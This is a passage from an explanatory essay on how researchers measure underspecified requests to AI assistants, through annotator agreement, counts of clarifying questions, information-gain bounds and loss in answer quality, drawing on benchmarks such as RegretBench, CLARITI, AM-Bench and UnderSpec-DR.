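| Closed-ended | 27.5% | "What is the capital of France?" |
| Subjective | 18.7% | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" |
| Incomplete | 18.3% | "What is the best team in the league?" |
| Ambiguous | 1.9% | "What is a transformer?" |

Malaviya and colleagues treat open-ended queries as underspecified because a good answer to "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" depends on how much the user already knows. This is true for users who need a particular level of explanation, but the query is open-ended without being underspecified if the user would be happy with any good explanation. The 76% therefore can't be read as a rate of underspecification.

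The experiment used language models to write follow-up questions and possible answers for each query, which served as context. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. Human evaluators then compared answers from three pairs of AI models under three conditions. In the first, nobody had the context; in the second, only the evaluators had it; and in the third, the models also had it when they wrote their answers. Each condition used 100 queries per pair of models, with three evaluators per query, for a total of 2,700 ratings.

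Their agreement score is the average share of evaluators who chose the most popular option (either answer, or a tie). A query scores 100% if all three evaluators agree, 67% if they split two to one, and 33% if each chooses a different option. The score makes agreement look higher than it is, since three people choosing at random would average 63%. The table therefore also shows in brackets the number of queries out of 100 on which all three evaluators agreed. These counts are calculated from the published agreement scores and the number of queries without a majority, which can be derived from the published win rates.

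| AI models compared | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for evaluators and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% (30) | 75.0% (32) | 76.0% (37) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% (18) | 71.3% (29) | 74.7% (34) |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% (29) | 74.0% (32) | 74.3% (36) |

The change in agreement when context is added is better evidence about missing context than the level of agreement. Evaluators who miss errors, dislike long answers or rate carelessly will probably do so with or without the context, so most of these effects cancel out when we subtract one level from the other. The comparison between the first two conditions is the cleanest because the answers are the same in both. When the AI models have the context too, they write new answers, and agreement could rise only because one of the new answers is clearly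 better.

In that cleaner comparison, agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but none of the three increases was statistically significant. The only significant change of the six was the 8.7-point rise for Claude and Llama when the AI models also had the context. All six changes were in the expected direction, so context probably helps, but 100 queries per pair are too few to say by how much.

Malaviya and colleagues also used language models as evaluators, on all 1,881 queries that three models had judged to need context. With the same answers, agreement among these evaluators rose by 7.8 to 10.6 points, and every increase was significant. The researchers suggest that language models may systematically check whether each answer meets the stated conditions. If so, the larger gain partly reflects how these evaluators work.

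A similar effect could have influenced the human results. Evaluators with context had to check each answer against every item of context before giving an overall preference, while the others gave only a preference. A shared checklist might increase agreement even if it contained nothing about what the user wanted. Giving another group of evaluators an irrelevant checklist would test this.

Ties also affect how much agreement to expect by chance. For Claude and Llama, the share of majority verdicts that were ties rose from 4% without context to 20% when everyone had it. People agree less often by chance when they spread their choices more evenly over the three options, so the gain in human agreement may be slightly understated. The language models almost stopped choosing ties once they had context, which would inflate their gain.

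Most of the disagreement remained after the evaluators received the context. Even when the AI models also had the context, all three human evaluators agreed on only 34 to 37 queries out of 100. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from preferences the context didn't mention, but some probably came from answers that were about equally good. Malaviya and colleagues note that people are less inclined to form a clear preference when both answers fit the context well. So two equally good answers to a fully specified request can produce as much disagreement as an underspecified request.

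Context also led evaluators to cite surface features such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often when explaining their judgments. Some of the disagreement about length and format in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may therefore result indirectly from missing context, since annotators who know nothing about the user have little else to judge by.

Evaluators can reverse which model's answers they prefer while their level of agreement changes little, so measuring only agreement would miss the reversal. When the language-model evaluators judged answers without context, they preferred Gemini's to GPT-4o's by 53% to 39%. When they judged the same answers with context, they preferred GPT-4o's by 54% to 46%.

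### Judging for oneself or for someone else

What disagreement measures also depends on the question annotators answer. If they say which summary they would want themselves, their answers can be used to estimate how much users' wishes vary, provided the annotators resemble the users.

If annotators instead say which summary the user probably wants, they could all name the most common preference, a short summary for experts. Disagreement would then be zero instead of 70%, and the request would look perfectly clear. This is the human equivalent of semantic collapse. The opposite error is also possible. Annotators who know little about the users may disagree about a request that the users all understand in the same way.

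Search research has used both kinds of question. At TREC, a conference that runs shared tests of search systems, assessors receive a detailed description of what someone is looking for and judge which documents match it. In *Beyond the Commons*, Teevan and colleagues cite agreement of over 94% for such judgments, and found 56% when people judged results for themselves. The two studies used different rating scales and numbers of results, so the 38-point gap isn't an exact measure. But we would expect a large gap if the detailed descriptions settle much of what a short query leaves open.

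How well people can guess someone else's wishes varies with the subject. Organisciak, Teevan and colleagues (2014), in *A Crowd of Your Own*, compared two ways of using paid online workers to predict one person's taste. In one, workers saw examples of the person's choices and guessed the rest. In the other, the researchers found workers with similar taste and used those workers' own preferences. Dumais reports how much each method reduced the prediction error, compared with using workers chosen at random:

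| What the person was choosing | Guessing the person's taste | Using similar workers' own taste |
|---|---|---|
| Salt shakers | 34% | 13% |
| Food in Boston | 9% | 22% |
| Food in Seattle | 19% | 20% |

In the follow-up *Matching and Grokking*, Organisciak concludes that guessing works well for simpler tasks, but that similar workers do better when the crowd is large and the reasons for a choice are hidden. Guessers may therefore disagree less about salt shakers than about food, even if people's wishes vary equally for both.

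The preference collections don't separate the two questions cleanly. MultiPref's annotators said which answer they preferred, while HelpSteer2's rated "overall helpfulness", which could mean helpful to themselves or to the person who wrote the request. Asking annotators to judge answers by their own needs works only if they could plausibly have made the request. For this reason, Teevan and colleagues encouraged participants to choose queries that interested them. An annotator without pelvic pain doesn't need an examination, so a study of that request would have to recruit patients or rely on annotators' guesses about what patients need.

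## Can underspecification be counted in clarifying questions?

Annotators often have to guess what a user wants, but an assistant can ask the user. If requests that leave more open take more questions to clarify, the number of clarifying turns could measure how underspecified a request is.

### The fewest questions that can work

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, value a question by its average information gain:

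I(*G*; *A*) = H(*G*) − E[H(*G*|*A*)]

*G* is the user's goal and *A* is the reply to a clarifying question. On average, the question reduces uncertainty about the goal by H(*G*) − E[H(*G*|*A*)]. This equals H(*A*) − E[H(*A*|*G*)], so it can't exceed H(*A*), the uncertainty about the reply. A yes-or-no reply has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so each yes-or-no question removes at most 1 bit on average. A request with an entropy of H bits therefore needs at least H such questions on average before the assistant knows for certain what the user wants.

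For "Summarise this report", the assistant asks about one possible wish at a time, starting with the most common, and stops at the first "yes". After three "no" replies, only the long summary for lay readers is left. This takes an average of 1.9 questions, against a minimum of 1.85.

| Question | Chance that it comes up | Bits it removes | Chance × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, for experts? | 100% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
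| Long, for experts? | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Short, for lay readers? | 30% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Total | 1.9 questions | | 1.85 bits |

The series needs slightly more than 1.85 questions on average because only its second question splits the remaining users evenly. The only other pattern that separates four wishes without redundant questions is to ask every user two, such as who the reader is and then how long the summary should be. Two is more than the series' average of 1.9, so 1.9 is the lowest possible average.

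The best series of questions always averages less than one question above the entropy. This margin matters most for requests that are nearly clear. If nineteen out of twenty users want the same summary, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, but the assistant still has to ask one question to be certain. A request that splits users evenly between two summaries also takes one question, although its entropy is 1 bit.

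The bound also depends on the form of the question. A question with *m* possible replies can remove up to log₂ *m* bits, so a menu of all four summaries identifies the one the user wants in one turn. So does an open question such as "What kind of summary do you want?", if the user gives a full reply. A count of turns therefore means little unless the researcher fixes what an assistant may ask in one turn.

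### Four counts for one conversation

Suppose a user wants a long summary for experts, and the assistant would have written a short one for experts if it hadn't asked anything. It asks who will read the summary, whether to use bullet points, how long the summary should be and whether there is anything else. The user has no view on bullet points and nothing to add. This conversation has at least four counts:

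- Two facts were missing from the request, the reader and the length.
- The assistant asked four questions.
- One question changed the answer, because the assistant would have written for experts anyway.
- Three turns passed before the assistant knew which of the four summaries the user wanted. If the rule is to stop when the user has nothing to add, the count is four.

Even missing facts are hard to count. Some are harmless, which *LHAW* classifies as "benign", and a fact missing from an answer may be in the request. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, examined notes that a language model had drafted from recordings of 3,000 primary-care visits. Of the facts missing from the drafts, 15% were in the transcript and another 33% were in the patient's medical record. Nearly half were things a clinician could supply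 in a short reply, such as an examination finding that nobody had said aloud. A language model classified the missing facts, so the percentages are rough.

### Requests with planted gaps

A researcher can control the number of missing facts by deleting facts from a complete request. In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with complete tasks in computational science, such as simulating the flow of a fluid around a cylinder. They introduced up to ten flaws into each, giving 1,142 requests. About half had missing details and the rest had contradictions.

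The model under test had eleven turns, enough to ask about ten problems and then write a complete specification of the task. It could ask only one question per turn and was told not to join two requests with "and". Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user and answered using the complete task. If the complete task didn't contain an answer, the simulated user told the model to make a reasonable assumption.

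On the requests with missing details, two of the five models behaved very differently. The table shows the average share of the planted gaps that each model asked about, then the share of its questions that were about a planted gap.

| Field | GPT-5.2: gaps found / questions on target | Claude Sonnet 4.6: gaps found / questions on target |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 65.7% / 75.4% | 52.2% / 88.4% |
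| Solid mechanics | 61.3% / 73.3% | 53.0% / 99.3% |
| Materials science | 91.4% / 67.9% | 35.0% / 60.3% |
| Partial differential equations | 66.4% / 75.0% | 18.4% / 100.0% |

GPT-5.2 asked about more than twice as many gaps in the materials science requests as Claude did, so a measure of underspecification based on these counts would depend on which model asked the questions. Questions that miss the planted gaps may still be useful, because the original tasks also left some points open. The number of planted gaps is therefore a lower bound on what was missing.

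Models also fill gaps without asking. In fluid mechanics, Claude's final specification settled every planted gap correctly for 49.7% of the requests. Only 25.2% met the stricter standard of asking the user about every gap and preserving the intended task. (The abstract gives 52.7% as the best result in fluid mechanics, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Claude was also the assistant for 73 contradictory requests about differential equations. It never asked about a contradiction, so counting questions would give these requests a score of zero, but its final specification fixed the problem in 31.5% of them.

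### What a fixed number of questions buys

Another approach is to limit the number of questions and measure how much they help. Cohen and colleagues did this for three tasks based on doctor-patient conversations: writing a clinical note, listing diagnosis codes and listing medical orders such as drugs and tests. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an answer, then asked questions of up to 20 words each and revised the draft after each reply of up to five words. The limit was one, three or five questions, and the model could stop early.

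The table shows scores on transcripts in which a language model replaced explicit facts with vague references, such as "same as last time" instead of a drug's name and dose. The score for notes is the share of facts recovered. The scores for codes and orders also penalize wrong entries.

| Questions allowed | Notes | Diagnosis codes | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 | 36.8 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 43.1 | 60.7 |
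| 3 | 73.6 | 45.4 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 69.1 |

Five questions added 6.3 points for notes, 10.7 for codes and 14.2 for orders. The scales differ, so these gains don't show that the conversations left more than twice as much open for orders as for notes. Cohen and colleagues estimate that one correct code can move the score for codes by about 10 points, while one recovered fact is worth 1 to 5 points in a note. On the unaltered transcripts, five questions raised the score for notes by 0.1 points and lowered the score for orders by 1.4.

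For the 3,000 real visits, Claude asked 9,088 questions for notes and 12,221 for codes under the three limits combined, about a third more for codes. The codes also needed harder questions, so one question for a note and one for a code are not equal units of work. Yes-or-no questions and requests for a single fact produced nearly all the improvement in the notes, but the codes kept improving when Claude could also ask the clinician to choose between several fine distinctions.

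Many questions did not help, and about 9% of them lowered the score, most often because Claude asked about something already settled and then introduced an error when it rewrote the draft. Simply counting questions means treating such questions as signs of missing information.

### The same requests with fewer questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how much the number of questions depends on which model asks them. They took real software bug reports and had GPT-5 remove one to three kinds of information from each, such as the error message or the steps to reproduce the bug. A model then asked all its questions at once, GPT-5 answered them using the original report, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug.

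They also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask about the kinds of information that had mattered most to the agent's success and to avoid questions the user couldn't answer. The table shows the results for 250 bug reports.

| Who asked | Average questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| CLARITI, after only the first stage of training | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
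| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 (its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three bugs) while asking 41% fewer questions. If the number of questions depended only on the request, both models would have asked about the same number. The difference remains even among useful questions, meaning those whose answers were in the original report but missing from the shortened one. These made up about 37% of each model's questions, or roughly 1.9 per report for GPT-5 and 1.1 for CLARITI.

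The minimum number of questions needed for a given level of success could still be a property of the request. CLARITI's result shows that 3.0 questions are enough for this agent to fix 36.8% of the bugs, whereas GPT-5's result alone would have suggested about five. A better questioner might need even fewer. But the minimum would also depend on the coding agent, because an agent that can reproduce an error by itself doesn't need to ask for the error message.

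The count also depends on how the questions are worded. For one bug in a tool that produces documents, GPT-5 nano asked for the build process, the exact commands and any custom scripts in a single question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted this as one question, just as they did CLARITI's request for the relevant software versions.

Deng and colleagues found a similar drop in the number of questions in simulated customer service for shops and airlines. Before training, a small model asked an average of 4.2 questions per task, and the agent it was helping completed 14.9% of the tasks. After they trained the model to ask questions that revealed more about the user's goal, it asked an average of 1.3, and the agent completed 17.8%.

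The rule for when to stop asking can also change the count, without any training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, REVOIR, that asks a question only if the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the burden of asking. For the summary request, REVOIR wouldn't ask about length if the user hardly minds a summary of the wrong length, even though the question can remove nearly one bit of uncertainty. When GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous questions, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR for about the same correctness.

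REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, since a wrong answer then did little harm. The other methods in that comparison, which used a small Llama model, asked more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set it to reason for longer, so the count can change even when the model and the request stay the same.

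Whether an assistant asks a question is no more reliable a measure than how often it asks. In tests on vague and complete instructions, *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that asked about similar shares of the vague instructions could still differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed. For example, an assistant that always asks would flag every vague instruction, but also every complete one.

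### Regret as a score for the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) introduced RegretBench, which scores both an assistant's clarifying questions and its final answer. Each request has a list of possible intents. For "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", the intents are different forts with that name. The benchmark picks one intent at random, with equal probability, and hides it from the assistant. A simulated user replies according to this intent. The assistant can ask up to five questions in its own words, and software matches each one to a detail that distinguishes the intents, such as the country, or marks it as irrelevant.

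The reward for a conversation is:

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*

*U* is 1 if the assistant settles on the hidden intent and 0 otherwise. *C* is the conversation's cost, which rises with the number of tokens the assistant writes. *P* adds penalties for faults such as irrelevant questions, questions after the intent is clear, and failing to answer before the limit. Unhelpful replies from the user also add to *P*.

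The same reward can be good on a hard request and poor on an easy one, so Ta and colleagues compare it with two others. *R*_ref is the reward of a reference planner, a program that chooses its questions from the benchmark's own list of distinguishing details. *R*_base is the best reward available for answering at once. Regret is how far the assistant falls short of the planner, and normalized regret divides this by how much the planner gains from asking:

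Normalized regret = (*R*_ref − *R*) / (*R*_ref − *R*_base)

In the summary example, an assistant that answers at once would be right a quarter of the time, because RegretBench treats all four wishes as equally likely. Its average reward, *R*_base, is therefore 0.25 if we ignore the deduction for writing the answer. If the planner's reward is 0.95 and the tested assistant's is 0.60, the regret is 0.35 and the normalized regret is 0.35/(0.95 − 0.25), or 0.5. An assistant that matched the planner would score 0, and one that did only as well as answering at once would score 1.

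These are the results for four of the models on factual questions with a cooperative user:

| Model | Average turns | Found the intent | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 83.9% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Another model, K2-V2, asked almost no questions, averaging 0.002 turns, and found the intent 39.1% of the time. All of these models faced the same requests. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were about equally successful, but Llama took almost one more turn per conversation. K2-Think V2 did so badly mainly because it wrote so much. Its average penalty was 4.58, more than four times the value of finding the intent.

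Normalized regret is therefore a score for the assistant's policy, meaning how it decides what to ask and when to stop. The division is meant to remove differences between requests, which a measure of underspecification should keep. The denominator is the part of the formula that describes the request. It is the gain from asking good questions instead of answering at once, and it could serve as a measure of underspecification. But it would need a complete list of intents and realistic probabilities, because equal weights can exaggerate the gain from asking, as they did in Zhang and Choi's tests.

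### Users, replies and limits

The number of turns also depends on the user. When Ta and colleagues made the simulated user vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.07 turns to 1.98 on the same requests, and it took 2.33 turns with a user who sometimes gave contradictory replies. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.63 turns to 2.03 with the vague user and 2.47 with the contradictory one.

Users can't answer some clarifying questions. A person who reports a bug can usually copy an error message but is unlikely to know what order the program's internal components run in. A question about that order adds to the count without removing any uncertainty. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions that the original bug report couldn't answer, GPT-5 nano asked only about things the shortened report already stated, and CLARITI asked nothing. CLARITI probably asked nothing because its training penalized poor questions,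 so its zero doesn't mean that the report was complete.

A reply can also raise new questions. If the user says the summary is for "the board", the assistant may need to ask whether the board members are experts. The entropy bound allows for this if the list of interpretations already covers every kind of board, because the bound averages over all possible replies. A researcher who lists only "experts" and "lay readers" would set the minimum too low.

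Most of these experiments avoid such difficulties by using a language model as the user and giving it the complete request or the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues' simulated clinician could see the reference answer, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what questions can achieve. If a simulated user reveals everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", every request takes one turn, so Deng and colleagues trained their model with a strict simulated user that gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. The choice of language model for this role may matter less. Somasekharan and colleagues tried three on 80 requests, and with each one the assistant resolved between 42.5% and 46.2% of the requests by asking about every problem.

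Finally, a limit on the number of questions hides differences between the requests that reach it. If the limit is ten, a request that needs thirty questions gets the same count as one that needs ten. K2-Think V2 averaged 4.08 turns when it could take only five, so it would probably have asked more without the limit. The effect is clearer in Malaviya and colleagues' study of missing context, where language models wrote an average of 9.32 follow-up questions for each of the 1,881 queries that needed context. The prompt told the models to write "up to 10", and the average could be that high only if at least 32% of the queries had all ten. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important, so most weren't padding, but the average still mainly reflects the limit.

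## Can it be measured by how much the answer suffers?

Counting clarifying questions gives a question about whether a summary should use bullet points the same weight as one about who will read it, even if the user cares only about the reader. Researchers can instead measure how much worse the answer gets when the request leaves something out. An omission is harmless if the summary is just as good without the missing detail.

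The experiment uses pairs of requests. The researcher starts with a request that states everything the user wants, removes some of the information and gives both versions to the same system. A judge then scores both answers against the full request. Wen and colleagues write this as a formula, given here with the sign reversed so that a positive number means a worse answer:

Quality loss = E[S(a(*q*); *q*) − S(a(*qᵣ*); *q*)]

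Here *q* is the full request, *qᵣ* is the reduced version, a(·) is the system's answer to a request, S(·; *q*) is the answer's score against the full request, and E is the average over all the requests tested. Both scores have to use *q*, because a judge who saw only the reduced request, such as "Summarise this report", might give full marks to a summary written for the wrong reader and find no loss.

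The same design can show which kinds of information matter most. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time from a model diagnosing patients. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. Symptoms may still be important despite the small drop, because the model may have inferred the illness from the other findings.

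### Comparing a request with its best wording

İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, turn this idea into a definition. They study requests for code that draws charts, and define a request's ambiguity as the error that a better wording would have avoided:

Ambiguity = Err(*I*, C(*U*)) − Err(*I*, C(*U\**))

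*I* is the chart the user has in mind, *U* is the user's wording, and C(*U*) is the code the model writes in response to it. *U\** is the reasonable wording that leads to the least error. If a model fails 50% of the time with the user's wording and 20% of the time with the best one, the ambiguity is 30 percentage points. The remaining 20% is due to the model, and no reasonable wording could prevent it.

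Nobody can find *U\** for certain, since that would mean trying every reasonable wording. It's also unclear which wordings are reasonable. İnan and colleagues suggest that any grammatical English might qualify, but a grammatical prompt could spell out the program line by line. The difference would then include the model's inability to work out the program on its own.

They approximated *U\** by showing a language model the correct code, the finished chart or the tests, and asking it to write a prompt that would lead to the right result. GPT-4o's code passed the tests 68.4% of the time with the original prompts and 87.7% with unambiguous rewritten ones. The gap of 19.4 points could be too small if the rewritten prompts were still unclear, or too large if they gave away part of the solution. İnan and colleagues call the approximation imperfect, and scores based on it did no better than chance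 at identifying the requests they had labelled underspecified. The regret that Ta and colleagues calculate has a similar limit, because it compares an assistant with their benchmark's planner rather than with the best possible conversation.

### The summary example in points

Suppose a summary is worth 1 if it has the right reader and length, 0.5 if one of these is wrong and 0 if both are. An assistant that can't ask questions does best by writing a short summary for experts:

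| What the user wants | Probability | Value of a short expert summary | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-short | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Expert-long | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Lay-short | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Lay-long | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.65 |

With the full request, the assistant would score 1 every time, so the quality loss is 0.35. If any summary that isn't fully right scores 0, the same default scores 0.40 and the loss is 0.60. The loss changes even though the request, the users and the 1.85 bits of entropy stay the same.

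Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula for what the best default earns:

V(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) U(θ, *a*)

Here *b*(θ) is the probability that the user has intent θ, and U(θ, *a*) is how much answer *a* is worth to that user. The value of a question is the average increase in V once the user replies. In the table's example, asking about length raises V from 0.65 to 0.85, and asking about the reader raises it to 0.80.

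This can reverse the ranking that entropy gives. If a wrong length lowers the answer's value by only 0.05, asking about length is worth 0.02 and asking about the reader 0.15, although asking about length removes more uncertainty (0.97 bits against 0.88). Dong and colleagues therefore treat the ambiguity of a request separately from how much a wrong answer matters. In their experiments, a correct guess in an animal game is worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10.

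Entropy is a kind of quality loss. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) defines uncertainty as the average difference in loss between not knowing something and knowing it. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* uses the name "generalized entropy" for the smallest possible average loss under a given scoring rule. Bits come from a rule under which the assistant states a probability for each of the four summaries and loses log₂(1/*p*) points, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one the user wants. It does best by stating the true shares, and then loses 1.85 points on average. A researcher who reports bits has therefore also chosen a scoring rule, though few people who want a summary would recognize it.

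### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

Wen and colleagues applied the paired design to deep research agents with a set of tests called UnderSpec-DR. They took queries from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, remove scope, technical terms or preferences, one kind at a time. Real users had most often added these three kinds of information when they reformulated their queries. In one query, the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* became "a fungus". Another version of each query lacked all three kinds of information.

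Two of the researchers checked the rewritten queries by hand. To test whether these queries were realistic, they also put real users' fuller queries through the same process and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the results from the users' first queries. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, while random guessing would give 50%.

The models tested were DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, two fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report on how well it covered what the full query called for. The table shows the average scores out of 100 for the full queries and for the versions with all three kinds of information removed.

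| Benchmark | DR Tulu-8B | GPT-5.4 with tools | Tongyi-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 79.1 → 29.4 | 61.0 → 21.5 | 84.0 → 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 47.7 → 30.8 | 52.4 → 37.7 | 43.8 → 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 45.7 → 25.8 | 39.1 → 21.4 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

Most real users would see smaller losses than these, because only 21% of the first queries that omitted something lacked more than one kind of information. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms still lowered scores significantly in most cases, but removing preferences often made no significant difference.

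The agents' use of sources hardly changed. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. Tongyi-DR doesn't give citations. One query asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for bleeding after tonsil removal. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. A reader who checked only the citations could easily miss this kind of failure.

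### Finishing the task and following the rules

The size of the loss depends on which outcome the researcher scores. *AM-Bench* shows this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. Each task has a full version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers combined five models with four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) and ran each of the 20 combinations three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

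They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it met the constraints of the full version, including any it hadn't seen. A run succeeds only if it passes both checks.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
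| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Across the two versions with unclear constraints, compliance fell by an average of 73.0 points, as mentioned earlier, but the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points. When the constraints were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. A researcher who scored only completion would conclude that there was little reason to state the constraints.

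The 73.0 points also depend on how the researchers built the tasks. They gave the agents tools that could reach protected information or act outside the constraints, so an agent that didn't know the rules had many chances to break them. In a workplace where nobody would think of taking the forbidden actions, leaving out the same rules might make almost no difference.

Agents that asked for the missing information got no reply, so their runs usually counted as unfinished even when the question was sensible. To estimate the effect, the researchers replaced the results of these runs with the same system's results on the full task. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%, recovering 24.1 of the 64.0 percentage points lost. When the constraints were missing, it recovered only 3.2 points, because agents rarely asked about them. The results for GPT-5.4 in UnderSpec-DR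 may have the same problem. On ResearchQA, it responded to 18.1% of the most heavily reduced queries by asking for clarification, and a question covers little of what a report should contain.

### When removing information helps

An average loss near zero can also come from large gains and losses that mostly cancel out. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed one constraint from each of many programming tasks and tested ten models. On HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, the share of tasks solved fell by 11.8 points on average. On LiveCodeBench's longer contest problems, it fell by only 0.9 points, but an average of 38.7 problems per model went from solved to unsolved, and 29.4 went the other way.

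Part of the explanation is that contest problems often give the same information several times, in the description, the examples and the input format, so deleting one mention may leave the request fully specified. Some constraints had also misled the models. One problem asked for the shortest route through a set of cities and said that roads could be up to 10⁹ units long. A model given this limit used a formula that works only for some road networks, but it found the right formula when the limit was removed.

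Some of the changes may be noise, since each model answered each version only once. Akli and colleagues also tested versions with typos and formatting errors but no missing information. These errors lowered the average score by 1.5 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. Most of the loss on HumanEval therefore comes from the missing constraint, but it's hard to tell whether that is also true on LiveCodeBench.

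Removing detail can also raise the score on an individual research query. When Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" with "a base" and "zeolite" with "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu's score on a query about purifying biogas rose from 59 to 84. The loss in score is then negative, which makes no sense as an amount of missing information, because the vaguer request can't contain more information about what the user wants than the original.

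### Good guesses and weak systems

An assistant can also avoid a loss by guessing correctly. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about treating a skin disease, but DR Tulu still discussed moderate and severe cases and scored 100 with and without the phrase. Stronger models tend to guess better. In a study by Yang and colleagues, o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of the requirements that the prompt left out, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. The same prompt therefore seems less underspecified when a stronger model answers it.

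A weak system can have a small loss because its score was already low. If it scores 10 out of 100 on the full request, it can't lose more than 10 points. This affects Wen and colleagues' conclusion that agents which score higher on full queries generally lose more when information is missing. Loss can reasonably be measured in points or as a share of the original score, and the two measures can rank agents differently. On ResearchQA, Tongyi-DR lost more points than GPT-5.4 (50.6 against 39.5), but GPT-5.4 lost a slightly larger share of its original score (65% against 60%).

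*AM-Bench* found that underspecification can also change how systems rank. Of the five models tested, the two GPT models had the highest success rates on the full tasks but the lowest average success rates across the underspecified versions.

*LHAW* deals with weak systems by using only tasks on which agents do reasonably well with full instructions. For one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, every reference model had to pass each task at least once in three tries. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 100% on the full tasks and 47% on versions with information removed. The drop can't be explained by Opus being unable to do the tasks, but 53 points isn't a fair estimate of the typical loss, because the researchers chose half of the 100 reduced versions on the basis that agents had failed them in every trial. The 100% also partly reflects the task selection, since a model that passed a difficult task once might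 fail it the next time.

### Which user's intent counts

The paired design requires the full request, which the researcher has only in an experiment. Even then, the "full" version may leave things out. İnan and colleagues examined 155 chart-drawing tasks from DS-1000, a benchmark whose creators meant its problems to be unambiguous, and judged 57% of the tasks ambiguous. If the "full" version is already missing something, comparing it with a shorter version will understate how much the shorter version leaves open.

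The full request also represents only one user. Suppose a researcher creates "Summarise this report" by shortening a request for a short expert summary. An assistant that writes short expert summaries by default will show a loss of 0. If the original request was for a long summary for lay readers, the same answer will show a loss of 1. The researcher would get the average of 0.35 only by testing all four originals and weighting each by how many users want it.

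The measured loss could depend on whose requests are tested. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that models' default answers suit people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies better than others, although human and machine evaluators agreed only weakly to moderately on this. If so, a test based on these people's requests would show smaller losses in answer quality than one based on other people's, even if the shortened requests were identical.

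Sometimes the shortened request is a clear request for something else. In an example from *LHAW*, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users". An agent that lists every user fulfills the second request but fails when scored against the first. *LHAW* tries to filter out such cases by checking whether all the agents reached the same new result and whether it satisfies the shortened request. UnderSpec-DR has no such filter, so some of its losses may come from agents giving good answers to broader questions.

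### The case for measuring loss anyway

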